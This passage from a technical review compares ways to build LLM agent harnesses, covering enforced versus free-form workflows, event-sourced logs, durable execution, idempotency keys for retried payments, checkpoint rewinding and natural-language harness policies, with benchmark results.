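Each of these languages has its own format. Oracle's Agent Spec is an attempt at a common one. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) compares it to ONNX, a format for moving machine-learning models between programs. An Agent Spec file describes agents, tools and "flows", which are graphs with two kinds of edge. Control edges determine which node may run next, and data edges determine which output feeds which input. An adapter translates the file for a particular framework.

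Amini and colleagues ran identical specifications in four frameworks: LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and Oracle's own WayFlow. The agents worked in all four, but their scores differed between frameworks on some tasks. On retail customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, with GPT-4.1, the same agent had a pass@1 of 62.5% in CrewAI and 73.5% in AutoGen, and a pass^4 of 38.6% in CrewAI and 52.6% in AutoGen. On factual questions with GPT-4.1 mini, CrewAI scored higher, at 81.1 against AutoGen's 67.9. On database queries, the four frameworks scored within a point of each other.

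Amini and colleagues attribute the customer-service differences to how the frameworks handle prompts, since each adds its own text around the instructions from the workflow's author. The model therefore receives some text that the specification does not control. Flows are even less portable than prompts, because AutoGen and CrewAI could not run the fixed flows in the tests.

The project is active. Version 26.1.2, the newest in Oracle's *Changelog*, added adapters for OpenAI's and Microsoft's agent frameworks and an extension for evaluating agents. Some updates break existing files. For example, one release began to reject properties with empty titles. LangChain's documentation lists the adapter for LangGraph, its framework. The adapters show that other companies' frameworks can load the format, but not how many teams use it. Salesforce opened the tools for Agent Script in April 2026 but kept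 the runtime closed, so anyone can check an Agent Script file but only Salesforce's servers can run it.

### The same workflow, followed freely or enforced

A model can also read a workflow as plain instructions, with no interpreter. Wang and colleagues tested whether enforcing the workflow helps by comparing three conditions on five benchmarks. In the first, the model reasoned from a single prompt containing all the necessary information. In the second, the prompt included the AgentSPEX workflow, and the model could follow it as it chose and call tools freely. In the third, the interpreter enforced that workflow. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WritingBench and GPT-5 on the other benchmarks.

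| Benchmark | Items | Single prompt | Workflow followed freely | Workflow enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench (chemistry) | 213 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 90.6 |
| StemEZ (physical chemistry) | 216 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 90 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 83.3 |
| ELAIPBench (AI research papers) | 403 | 37.2 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| WritingBench (writing) | 120 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 81.0 |

The last two columns are the most useful to compare because they use the same model and workflow. Enforcement added 9.9 points on ELAIPBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about full research papers, and 5.5 points on ChemBench. On both benchmarks, the model scored lower with an unenforced workflow than with no workflow. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to keep track of the procedure while solving the problem.

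Most of these gaps are small. The difference is five questions out of 90 on ChemBench, six on SciBench and four on StemEZ. On ELAIPBench it is about 40 questions, with a rough 95% interval of 3 to 17 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Wang and colleagues report single-attempt scores without intervals and describe no reruns of AgentSPEX, so ELAIPBench is the only firm result of the five. Enforcement may not be the whole cause of that gap, because an enforced `task` starts with a clean context, while the freely acting model carries its entire history. Replacing every `task` with `step` would separate the two effects by keeping the enforced order and restoring the history.

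The other two benchmarks used different comparisons. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, AgentSPEX scored 100%, compared with the 99.6% OpenAI had published for GPT-5 with Python. The 0.4-point difference is smaller than the 3.3 points a single problem is worth.

AgentSPEX averaged 77.1% on SWE-bench Verified across Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and mini-swe-agent averaged 76.2%. The 0.9-point difference is smaller than the sampling error of either score. With Opus 4.5, Live-SWE-Agent scored highest at 78.0%, followed by AgentSPEX at 77.2% and mini-swe-agent at 76.8%. With Opus 4.6, AgentSPEX scored 77.0%, mini-swe-agent 75.6% and Live-SWE-Agent 71.2%. Wang and colleagues emphasize that AgentSPEX's score changed least between the models, and argue that harnesses with prompts and control logic mixed into Python are more sensitive to a change of model. But mini-swe-agent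 is also a Python program and lost only 1.2 points, so that design alone is a poor explanation for Live-SWE-Agent's 6.8-point drop.

*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also supports enforcement. It presents ARTIC, a compiler that turns a written procedure into enforced steps. On 488 problems from 11 professional workflows, the compiled versions solved 28 percentage points more of the problems than agents following the original text. They were also 56 points more consistent across repeated runs of the same workflow and 32 points more consistent across models.

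Xu and colleagues also explain why dividing a procedure into steps may not be enough. In one example, an agent must refer a patient to complex care if the patient has a high risk score *or* a recent acute episode. Given the whole text, the agent may read "or" as "and", or rely on the doctor's letter, which requests a different kind of care. A simple conversion into steps can leave one step with the same documents and compound rule, so the agent can make the same mistakes. ARTIC makes each step declare which intermediate results it reads and writes. It estimates how many branches each step contains, how much text it has to carry, and how much information would have to survive compaction, then splits the steps that are too demanding for the model. In the referral example, the step that decides on complex care receives the risk score and the record of recent episodes but not the doctor's letter.

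The translation can itself introduce errors. Without ARTIC's check that the compiled workflow still matches the original, performance fell by 16 points.

### A procedure that worked better in the prompt

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, reach the opposite conclusion. They drew up flowcharts for booking travel, troubleshooting Zoom and handling insurance claims. In one condition, LangGraph ran the flowchart, giving the model the instructions for one node at a time and making an extra model call at each fork to choose the branch. In the other, the model had the whole flowchart in its prompt and followed it without an orchestrator. Both conditions used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran 200 simulated conversations per procedure. The table gives the percentage of conversations that failed.

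| Procedure | Nodes | Run by LangGraph | Flowchart in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 24.0 | 11.5 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 17.0 | 5.0 |

A conversation failed if the judge, also a Claude model, gave it three points or fewer out of five for task success. Claude might favour the prompt version's freer style, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score everything again. GPT-4.1 rated the prompt version significantly higher in 11 of 15 comparisons and LangGraph higher in none. However, the prompt version cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation because it sent the full flowchart with every call.

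Dennis and colleagues blame the failures on fragmentation, since the model sees only one node's instructions at a time and a wrong turn affects everything after it. Their sample conversations are weaker evidence for this than the scores. In one pair, about a microphone that isn't working, the simulated customer tells the prompt-based agent that the browser lacked permission to use it, but tells the LangGraph agent that the browser already has permission. The two agents had different problems to solve. Such differences should largely even out over 200 conversations, but a single pair cannot show why one agent failed.

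The LangGraph version did not enforce the procedure quite as AgentSPEX or ARTIC does, because a model call still chose among the branches the graph allowed and could choose wrongly. The procedures were also short, with the longest taking up about 4,000 tokens, or 2% of the context window, whereas ELAIPBench asks about entire research papers. The agents also used no outside tools. Enforcement may help most when a step involves a lot of material, and may do harm when each reply depends on the whole conversation. This would explain both results, but neither team tested it. Dennis and colleagues limit their conclusion to strong models following a known procedure, and accept that weaker models or agents with external tools may still benefit from an orchestrator.

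### When the task departs from the plan

The main objection to a fixed workflow is that its author cannot foresee every case. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, describing flows as more deterministic and reliable than free agents but less flexible.

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) tested an extreme form of advance planning, in which a model wrote a complete workflow before seeing any concrete input and the workflow then ran without further model calls. In the comparison condition, the model chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. The tests covered 650 business procedures in 3,220 variants, which differed in their inputs, branches and errors. The main score reflected both how closely a run matched a reference run and whether it made the right changes.

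Deciding step by step was more accurate than planning in advance for every model. The gap was 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5, the last two with reasoning switched on. Deciding step by step also took about 23 times as many model calls per procedure, averaged across three models, partly because each advance plan was reused for about five variants.

Many of the advance plans failed because of errors in the plans themselves rather than surprises during the run. When Liu and colleagues let models revise their plans after seeing how they ran, accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average. In the three models they examined closely, 93% of the gain came from plans that had been invalid from the start. Most of the repaired plans had the wrong type of argument or a faulty reference to an earlier step. A checker can find such errors before a run, and models revising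 from its error messages alone achieved about three quarters of the gain. This favours explicit formats, which make such checks possible. But for most of the models, a large gap remained even after revision.

AgentSPEX is much less rigid than these plans, because the model works inside each operation and can respond to a failed search or a missing file. Wang and colleagues also let an agent use whole workflows as tools. The agent chooses which procedure to run, and the interpreter enforces the order of its steps. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) describes another compromise, in which a conventional workflow engine controls the process but pauses at set points. A model-based agent then recommends a route or a change, and the engine applies it and continues.

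These designs can adapt to unexpected results only where the workflow's author has provided for it. In AgentSPEX, a model that finds a contradiction while writing a report can search again within that operation, but it cannot send the run back to an earlier operation unless the author has written a loop. The seven benchmarks do not test how much this limit matters, because Wang and colleagues wrote workflows for each benchmark and their agents never had to follow a plan made for a different kind of task.

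## Keeping the state of a run outside the model

A workflow file fixes the order of the steps but doesn't record how far a particular run has got. That progress is part of the run state, which a simple harness keeps in the memory of one process. If the process crashes, the model cannot restore the run state because it keeps nothing between calls. Zhou and colleagues list this lack of continuity as one of three recurrent weaknesses of an unaided model. The usual remedy is to write every model output, tool call and result to an event log as it happens, and to store the log where it will survive a crash.

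### Rebuilding state from the log

The technique comes from data systems, where engineers call it event sourcing. The program never overwrites its current state. It appends each change to the log and calculates the state from the whole list, much as a bank can calculate a balance from deposits and withdrawals. If *S*₀ is the empty state and *eᵢ* is the *i*-th event, then

*Sᵢ* = *f*(*Sᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

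where *f* is ordinary code with no random element. Anyone who applies *f* to the same log gets the same state.

In the README task, the log would hold the user's request, the model's request to run `cat`, the file's contents, the proposed edit and its result. The harness can use these entries to work out the messages for the next model call, the list of changed files, the money spent and any tool call that still lacks a result. Compaction is also less risky, because the harness can add the summary to the log and leave the original messages in place.

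*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime built this way. Each event has a timestamp, the name of whatever produced it and, if an earlier event caused it, a pointer to that event. A demonstration that researches three companies made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, which produced 671 events. Nakajima acknowledges that replay slows down as the log grows, that the runtime cannot yet start from a saved midpoint, and that old logs need converting when the event format changes.

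*L3M* (2026) treats several features of a harness as this one calculation over different parts of the log. The harness uses every event to continue a run, and only the events up to a chosen point to rewind it. To fork a run, it copies the events up to that point and appends new ones to the copy. The harness also calculates from the log whether it should next send the model a notice, call the model or end the turn. A restarted harness therefore chooses its next action by the same rule as one that never stopped.

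### Checkpoints and durable execution

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state that lets the harness resume without replaying the log from the beginning. After each step, the AgentSPEX harness saves a checkpoint containing the step's identifier, the workflow's variables and the state of the sandbox. Wang and colleagues explain that, to resume, the harness restores the variables, skips the completed steps and reconnects to the original sandbox. After a crash partway through a step, the run restarts from the beginning of that step, so it may have to repeat many tool calls if the step is a long `task`.

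Durable-execution systems save progress in smaller pieces. In Temporal, a widely used one, the developer divides a program into a workflow, which holds the coordinating logic, and activities, which interact with the outside world. Temporal's server records the result of each activity. After a crash, a new process reruns the workflow code from the beginning, and Temporal supplies the recorded result of any activity that has already finished. The workflow code has to be deterministic so that the rerun matches the recorded history. Pydantic's *Durable Execution with Temporal* applies this to agents built with Pydantic AI, a Python framework. The agent's loop runs as the workflow, and model requests and tool calls run as activities.

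Engineers disagree about how well durable workflows suit agents. In *LogAct*, a design from Meta, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) object that these workflows need a developer to lay out the control flow in advance and write an undo action for each step, while an agent's model chooses its steps during the run. Temporal (2025) had already answered the point about control flow by explaining that only the loop has to be deterministic, and that "call the model, run the tool it asks for, repeat" is deterministic once the history contains the model's replies. The point about undo actions still holds, because nobody has written one for a command that the model composes during the run.

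### Replaying an answer and asking for it again

When a harness replays a run, it reads the model's recorded replies instead of calling the model again. ActiveGraph hashes the entire request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions, and returns the stored reply if the hash matches an earlier request. In permissive mode, it sends a changed request to the model as a new call. In strict mode, it runs the agent's code again, compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. Code that reads the clock directly passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode, which shows the developer the event that caused the failure.

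A successful strict replay shows that the code around the model is deterministic, but not that the agent would do the same thing tomorrow, because a new call to the model can bring a different reply. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 656 combinations of task, model and recovery strategy three times each, with random sampling turned off. All three runs ended the same way for only 75% of the combinations. Nakajima's demonstration produces identical logs every time because all its model and tool responses come from recordings. Replaying recordings is enough for an auditor who wants to know what happened, but no log can guarantee a user the same quality of result next week.

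### A crash after the payment

Replay is also safe only for events recorded in the log. Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $40. The model requests a call to the `create_charge` tool. The harness runs the tool and the billing service takes the money, but the process dies before the harness stores the result. A new process then opens the log.

If the harness records only results, the new process finds no trace of the payment and makes it again. Joshi therefore has the harness log any call with side effects before the tool starts, and LogAct does the same. The new process then finds a call without a result, but the log is identical whether the old process died before sending the request, the request is still on its way through the network, or the customer has already paid. The table gives the number of charges that each response would produce.

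| What the new process does | Request never left | Customer already charged | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries blindly | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Skips the payment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks, and retries if it finds no charge | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Retries with the same operation identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Durable execution does not remove the problem. Pydantic warns that an activity that fails partway restarts from the beginning, which is the case described in the first row of the table.

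An operation identifier, usually called an idempotency key, is a label for one intended payment, and the harness sends it with every attempt. The billing service stores the label with the outcome. If the same label arrives again, the service returns the original outcome without charging again. The harness can therefore retry until it gets an answer, and the payment will be charged exactly once.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that a payment is made exactly once. If the first request never left, a harness that finishes the job must eventually send another, say within a time *T*. Suppose instead that the first request did leave but takes longer than *T* to arrive. Until it arrives, every check gives the same result as if it had never left, so the harness sends another request and the customer pays twice. The harness can avoid this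 only if it knows the longest time a request can spend in transit and waits that long before checking.

The identifier has to stay the same across the crash. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it as

*k* = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

where the time bucket is a rounded timestamp. This has two weak points. A process that recovers in the next time bucket would calculate a different key and pay again, and two intended payments of the same amount to the same customer within one bucket would share a key. It is safer to generate the key once and write it to the log with the call. The harness should also resend the recorded call and not ask the model to compose it again, since a changed payload would produce a new key under this formula, and services such as Stripe reject a known key that arrives with different details.

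Li measured how much this matters in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models and six services. The faults were lost replies, errors, duplicated deliveries and delayed requests, not harness crashes, but they leave the agent with the same uncertainty. Automatic retries hidden from the model cut the share of episodes with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%. The six strongest models almost always checked before retrying when a reply was lost, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of those episodes, but they duplicated it in 56% of episodes where the request was still on its way. Letting every write accept a key reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry, and a harness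 that attaches and stores the keys would prevent both mistakes.

When a service accepts no key, as is true of many, Joshi's harness closes the interrupted call with the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Other harnesses refuse to continue until a person has resolved the uncertainty. Li's results support asking a person when a check might miss a pending action. Agents duplicated writes that they had no way to check in 13% of episodes, largely because they usually asked a human operator about them. For writes that they could check, the figure was 28 to 31%. The wording of the harness's message can also increase duplicates. When one safety layer announced that it would verify before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often, and its duplicates of delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

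### Restoring the files as well as the conversation

An event log recovers the conversation, but an agent's work also exists as files, which have to match the conversation. AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of both before each model decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short summary of what it has learned. The system then restores both from that checkpoint and adds the summary.

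In one of Zhuang and colleagues' test tasks, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. The agent ran the cataloguing tool with a wrong setting, and the tool overwrote all six. An agent that continued from there recreated malformed files, but with different contents, and met nine of the ten requirements. An agent that started over recovered the original files but lost its repairs, and after 26 restarts it had met eight. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before the mistake and met all ten.

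On 82 tasks with GPT-5.4, rewinding both the files and the conversation raised success from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%, while restoring only the conversation gave 43.9%, which is lower than with no rewinding. A model that reads an old conversation while working on newer files is misinformed about its own work, so a harness that resumes from a log without checking the workspace could make a run less likely to succeed.

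The size of the gain depends on the setting. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves, and after every failed submission the agent learned the first requirement it had missed, which reliably showed when it was stuck. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%, or four tasks out of 89. AgentRewind cannot reverse anything outside the workspace. If the agent rewinds past a payment, the money is still spent, but the restored conversation no longer includes the payment, so the agent will know about it only if its summary mentions it.

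### Changing one instruction and holding the rest constant

Developers can use the same records to test a prompt. To test a change to the last instruction of a long workflow, a developer normally has to rerun all the earlier steps, which will produce different outputs. The developer then can't tell whether a better report came from the new wording or from better search results.

Wang and colleagues call their solution selective trace replay. The AgentSPEX harness records the model's responses, the tool results and the state of the conversation at every step. The developer chooses how many steps to load from an earlier trace, and live execution begins after them. In the research workflow that turns a topic into a report, the developer would load the search queries and the summary from the old run, change the instruction for the report, and rerun only the report step. Forks in ActiveGraph serve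 the same purpose. According to Nakajima, a 200-step run forked at step 150 needs new model calls only from that step onward.

The live part is still a fresh sample from the model, so one new report is weak evidence about the new instruction. A fair comparison runs the old and new instructions several times each from the same point. It should also use more than one recorded trace, because wording that helps with a good summary may not help with a poor one. The method saves the least work when the edited instruction comes early, since every later step responded to the old output and has to run again. Tools in the live part also have real effects, so a developer testing a prompt just before a payment should use a test account. Wang and colleagues describe the feature but report no experiment with it.

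### Hosting the log, the controller and the sandbox separately

Anthropic moved the session log and the sandbox out of the process that runs the harness. The harness writes to the log with `emitEvent`. After a crash, `wake` starts a new harness and `getSession` fetches the log for it. The harness runs tools in the sandbox with `execute`, which takes a tool's name and input and returns text. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports the failed call to Claude as a tool error, and if Claude retries, `provision` builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe.

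The redesign also has benefits that have little to do with crashes. The harness can read back events that compaction had removed from the context window. Access tokens stay outside the sandbox, so code written by the model cannot reach them. Claude can also start generating a response before any sandbox exists. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first token of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the wait at the 95th percentile by over 90%. It gives no other measurements for the redesign, such as the number of sessions lost before and after. It also does not explain what a new harness does about a tool call that was running when the old one crashed.

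Separating the parts also introduces a new kind of failure. A controller that has stopped responding may only be slow, and if a replacement takes over, two controllers are issuing commands for one task. In LogAct, a new controller first appends a log entry that names it as the one in charge. If that entry lands at position 9 and a late command from the old controller lands at position 10, every other component ignores the command. Joshi's harness guards against the same problem on a single computer with a lock file. After a crash, LogAct's controller can safely replay the log, but the component that carries out actions never repeats one automatically. It reports that it has restarted, and the model inspects the environment before proposing what to do next. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) adds that a hosted service's recovery system runs on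 one company's infrastructure, which can also fail.

### Evidence that logs make faults easier to find

The argument for these designs is that they make debugging easier. In ActiveGraph, a reader who doubts a revenue figure in a report can trace it back to its source document and the exact model request that produced it, whereas engineers using Anthropic's old container could not tell which component had failed. But Nakajima, Anthropic, Wang and colleagues, and the team behind LogAct did not time anyone looking for a fault, so the claim rests on argument and practitioners' reports, some of them from vendors. At a Temporal workshop covered by AI Engineer, the speaker recalled an unnamed startup's estimate that the share of its developers' time spent on business logic rose from 25% to 75% after it adopted Temporal's cloud service. That estimate covers effort in general, not debugging specifically.

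Two cases come closer to showing an agent diagnosing a problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues asked an agent to calculate checksums for about 2,000 folders, and repeated the task until the eighth run exceeded its time limit. That run had finished 1,184 folders. A second agent read the log, noticed that the code listed and sorted every file on a slow network drive, replaced that part and completed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. This was a single run, and the prompt had told the second agent to fix any obvious cause of slowness. No agent attempted the same recovery without the log.

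The other case was an accident. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared the cost of several harnesses and published figures in August that were wrong. Some harnesses count cached tokens as input tokens and others don't, but Arjmandi's software assumed they all used the same convention. As a result, the running cost estimate for one harness was five to eight times too high. The platform had kept the raw usage of every turn, so Arjmandi could find the error and recalculate the costs without running the agents again. Another 58 runs had ended without a usage record, so their costs couldn't be recovered from the log. Depending on which harness those costs belonged to, one harness could have cost anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as the other.

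Zhuang and colleagues also cite studies by Zhu and colleagues (2025) and Barke and colleagues (2026) on diagnosing failures from the traces of finished runs. Any such method depends on a complete and accurate trace, which a log does not guarantee. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom, the harness immediately reported its result as "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running until it finished.

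## The same harness as code, as a prompt and as a natural-language policy

AgentSPEX uses a program to enforce the order of steps in a written workflow, whereas Pan and colleagues give a written policy to a language model, which works out during the run what each sentence requires. They call the document a natural-language agent harness and the system that executes it the Intelligent Harness Runtime. They published the design in March 2026 and revised it in May with a largely new evaluation. This evaluation compares three versions of the same harness: the original code, the policy text used as an ordinary prompt, and the policy text executed by the runtime.

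### Four layers

The lowest layer is the base agent, a program that calls a model in a loop and gives it a single tool, a terminal. The model can use the terminal to read and write files, run programs and start another copy of the base agent with its own task. Pan and colleagues describe this layer as minimal, though the experiments used Codex CLI, which is a large program.

The runtime policy sits above it and is the same set of instructions for every harness. Under this policy, the first agent, called the parent, must organize the run and leave the work to child agents, so even a harness designed for one agent runs as a parent with one child. The policy also covers what to pass to a child, where to keep files and what evidence a run must leave behind.

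The third layer is the policy document, which an engineer replaces to get a different harness. The fourth layer is the scripts and adapters, the code for exact operations such as running tests.

The main difference from AgentSPEX is that two of these layers are text. If the policy requires a second agent to approve a patch, the parent reads instructions in two documents not to finish without that approval, but no interpreter enforces them.

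Pan and colleagues treat the agent call, and not the model call, as the basic unit of a run. A task is *T* = (*p*, *F*, *κ*), where *p* is the prompt, *F* the input files and *κ* a contract that lists the required outputs, the budget, the permissions and the conditions for completion. An agent call is then

AgentCall(*T*, Ω) = (*A*, ΔΩ, *y*)

where Ω is the state of the files and environment when the child starts, *A* is the set of files it had to produce, ΔΩ is everything it changed and *y* is its closing report. The parent can compare *A* with *κ* without reading the child's whole conversation. A plain model call is the special case in which the contract allows one answer and no actions.

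### A five-line policy at work

In the README task, nothing obliged Codex to check the diagram before finishing. A policy for the same task could close that gap in five lines:

1. The task is complete when README.md contains a diagram of the main components and their connections.
2. Write a state file before delegating. Include the goal, the source folders and the one file that may change.
3. One agent reads the source code and edits README.md.
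4. Run `render_check` on the diagram, then have a new agent compare it with the source code.
5. If either check fails, pass on the faults and allow one more attempt. If that fails too, report the task as incomplete.

Here `render_check` is a short script that tries to draw the diagram and returns an error if it can't.

The parent begins with the runtime policy, these five lines and the user's request in its context. It takes line 1 as the contract. For line 2 it runs a terminal command that writes the goal, the folders and the permitted file to a state file. It then makes a folder called `children/001`, puts a `TASK.md` in it and starts a new copy of the base agent with that file as its task. This child has an empty conversation, so all it knows is what the parent put in the folder. (A policy can also have a child inherit the parent's conversation, which avoids losing information but gives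 up the clean start.)

The child carries out line 3 and writes a `RESPONSE.md` describing what it did. The parent adds an entry to `task_history.jsonl`, an append-only list of the children it has launched and the results it has accepted. For line 4, the parent runs the script, then creates `children/002` for the second check. That folder contains the user's request and the location of the README, but should omit the first child's opinion of its own work. If the second child reports that the diagram omits the database, the parent follows line 5 by sending that fault to a third child and repeating both checks. If the new diagram passes, the parent's final response points to the README and to the checking child's report approving it.

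Only the script is certain to behave as written. If the parent forgets the state file and launches the first child anyway, no error message appears. To make line 2 hold every time, an engineer could write a launch script that doesn't start a child when the file is missing, so that code enforces the clause as well as the policy stating it. Line 1 refers to the "main" components without naming them, so the agent that draws the diagram and the agent that checks it may use different lists.

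### Scores and costs

Pan and colleagues ran the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini on three benchmarks, each with a different harness. The harnesses were Live-SWE-Agent, SeeAct (which operates desktop applications) and the terminal harness whose stopping rule failed. The costs are averages per task.

| Benchmark | Version | Solved (%) | Model calls | Tool calls | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Minutes |
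|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Code | 67.0 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 0.28M | 3,500 | 28.9 |
| | Prompt | 77.0 | 36.4 | 48.0 | 2.2M | 27,500 | 5.7 |
| | Runtime | 73.0 | 41.0 | 63.4 | 2.2M | 32,300 | 6.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Code | 36.0 | 223.2 | 122.9 | 10.4M | 17,500 | 19.5 |
| | Prompt | 57.3 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 3.1M | 51,800 | 11.1 |
| | Runtime | 53.9 | 56.4 | 78.0 | 4.2M | 74,800 | 13.5 |
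| OSWorld | Code | 47.1 | 23.3 | 47.8 | 1.4M | 8,900 | 9.0 |
| | Prompt | 47.9 | 35.3 | 39.2 | 1.1M | 12,300 | 4.9 |
| | Runtime | 46.3 | 40.9 | 48.6 | 1.1M | 13,600 | 5.5 |

The plain prompt scored highest on all three benchmarks. It also used fewer model calls, tool calls and output tokens than the runtime on each one. Both versions used the same policy text, model and Codex CLI, so comparing them fairly measures what the runtime policy and its child agents contribute. On these benchmarks, they did not improve the scores and increased the time taken by 7% to 22%.

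None of the three gaps exceeds the sampling error for two independent sets of runs, so they do not show that the runtime makes agents worse. On Terminal-Bench the gap is three tasks out of 89. Pan and colleagues do not state how many tasks they used on the other two benchmarks, but the percentages allow a guess. The OSWorld scores would fit 173 and 167 solved tasks out of 361. The SWE-bench scores are whole percentages, which would fit 100 tasks, but later tests start from the same 73.0% and change in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 tasks and a gap of 20.

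Pan and colleagues conclude from the table that harness policy can move from code into text and still drive an agent about as well. The table supports this modest conclusion. Both text versions also beat the code by a wide margin on two benchmarks, but that does not show that text is a better form for a policy, because the code versions did not run on Codex CLI.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its harness on mini-swe-agent. It rewrites the opening prompt to explain how the model can create its own tools and adds a reminder after every step to consider making one, but it leaves the loop unchanged. Most of this "code" harness's distinctive policy was therefore already written in English, and moving it to Codex CLI mainly changed the code that ran it. Adding these instructions to mini-swe-agent raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 to 4.8 points across four models.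 Moving to Codex CLI, with the policy already in place, raised the score by 10 points. That gain is more likely to come from a good fit between Codex CLI and GPT-5.4 mini, both made by OpenAI, than from the form of the policy.

According to *Meta-Harness* (2026), the terminal harness was built on a different base, an existing agent called Terminus-KIRA, from which it inherited its completion checklist. The automatic search added a snapshot of the sandbox to the first prompt so that the model would not spend two to four turns finding out which tools and files it had. The harness's faulty stopping rule could account for much of the gap on this benchmark.

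In two of the code harnesses, the model also wrote far fewer tokens per call than in the text versions. Dividing output tokens by model calls gives about 150 tokens per call for the code version of Live-SWE-Agent and about 750 to 800 for the two text versions. On Terminal-Bench, the figures are about 80 for code and over 1,200 for text. On OSWorld, where the scores are nearly equal, all three versions wrote between 330 and 390 tokens per call. The model may have reasoned less in the first two code harnesses, which would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to how the policy was written, or the harnesses may count reasoning tokens differently. It isn't possible to tell which from the published totals.

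Live-SWE-Agent used nearly eight times as many prompt tokens under the runtime as in its original code. The plain prompt used just as many, so the increase came with the move to Codex CLI, not with having a model interpret the policy. The difference in speed is harder to explain. The code version took 29 minutes over 23 calls, or 74 seconds per call, against 9 seconds per call under the runtime. Pan and colleagues suggest that the text versions are quicker partly because the model can choose how much to do in each action. Since the code version made fewer calls and wrote less in each, slow tools or slow model serving seem at least as likely to explain the difference.

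The May comparison has no run of Codex CLI with the bare task and no policy, so we can't tell whether the policy text had any effect. The March version included a baseline without a harness policy, and the results on individual cases were mixed. The full runtime solved a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that the baseline failed to solve. On a bug in Django, a web framework, the lighter setups succeeded and the full runtime failed, apparently because the shortest route to a patch was the best one.

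### How closely the text reproduced the code

Versions with equal scores could still behave quite differently, so Pan and colleagues also examined how Live-SWE-Agent and the terminal harness behaved. They counted signs of verification in each run and scored how closely the two text versions resembled the code version on seven features, including tool use and the boundaries between contexts.

The runtime policy led to more verification than the plain prompt, as intended. Its runs averaged 9.9 verification signals on SWE-bench, against 6.5 for the prompt, and 22.8 on Terminal-Bench, against 13.2. The extra checking did not produce a higher score. The code version of the terminal harness averaged 45 signals, but its repeated requests for confirmation may have inflated that number.

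The resemblance scores are less favourable to the runtime. In fourteen comparisons across the two harnesses, the plain prompt was closer to the original code in nine, the runtime was closer in four, and one was a tie. This is partly due to the runtime's design, which always puts a parent above the agent doing the work. The plain prompt kept the work in one agent, as the original harnesses did, and scored a perfect 1.00 for context boundaries on both benchmarks, while the runtime scored 0.76 and 0.81. The runtime's structure might be the closer match for a harness that already has several roles, but the audit included no such harness.

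On OSWorld, the match was looser because the policy fixed goals and evidence but not individual actions, and the model often took a different route. In the March version, which used a different desktop harness called OS-Symphony, the original code worked from screenshots and kept trying to repair its clicks. In one task, it got stuck on a settings window, while the runtime version changed the same setting from the command line and finished only after confirming that the service was running. In another, the runtime version edited the contents of a PowerPoint file directly instead of dragging objects around the slide.

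The runtime led that comparison by 47.2% to 30.4%. The lead disappeared with SeeAct in the May version, so the earlier result may have had more to do with OS-Symphony than with written policies. Someone using an agent to test whether an application's buttons work would also count the PowerPoint route as a failure, so a policy for that job would have to forbid it.

### Information lost between agents

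Each child starts with an empty conversation, so it lacks anything the parent leaves out of its task file unless it finds that information again. Pan and colleagues measured recall for these handoffs, roughly the share of information meant for the next agent that reached it, and got scores of 0.32 and 0.55. They list handoff loss first among the problems left to fix, ahead of the fixed overhead of the runtime's instructions and its redundant calls. Handoff loss is also a plausible reason the runtime scored a little below the plain prompt, which has no handoffs.

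Low recall isn't always a fault, because the README policy deliberately keeps the first child's opinion from the agent that checks its work. Missing information matters only if it would have changed the next agent's actions, and two later experiments came closer to measuring this.

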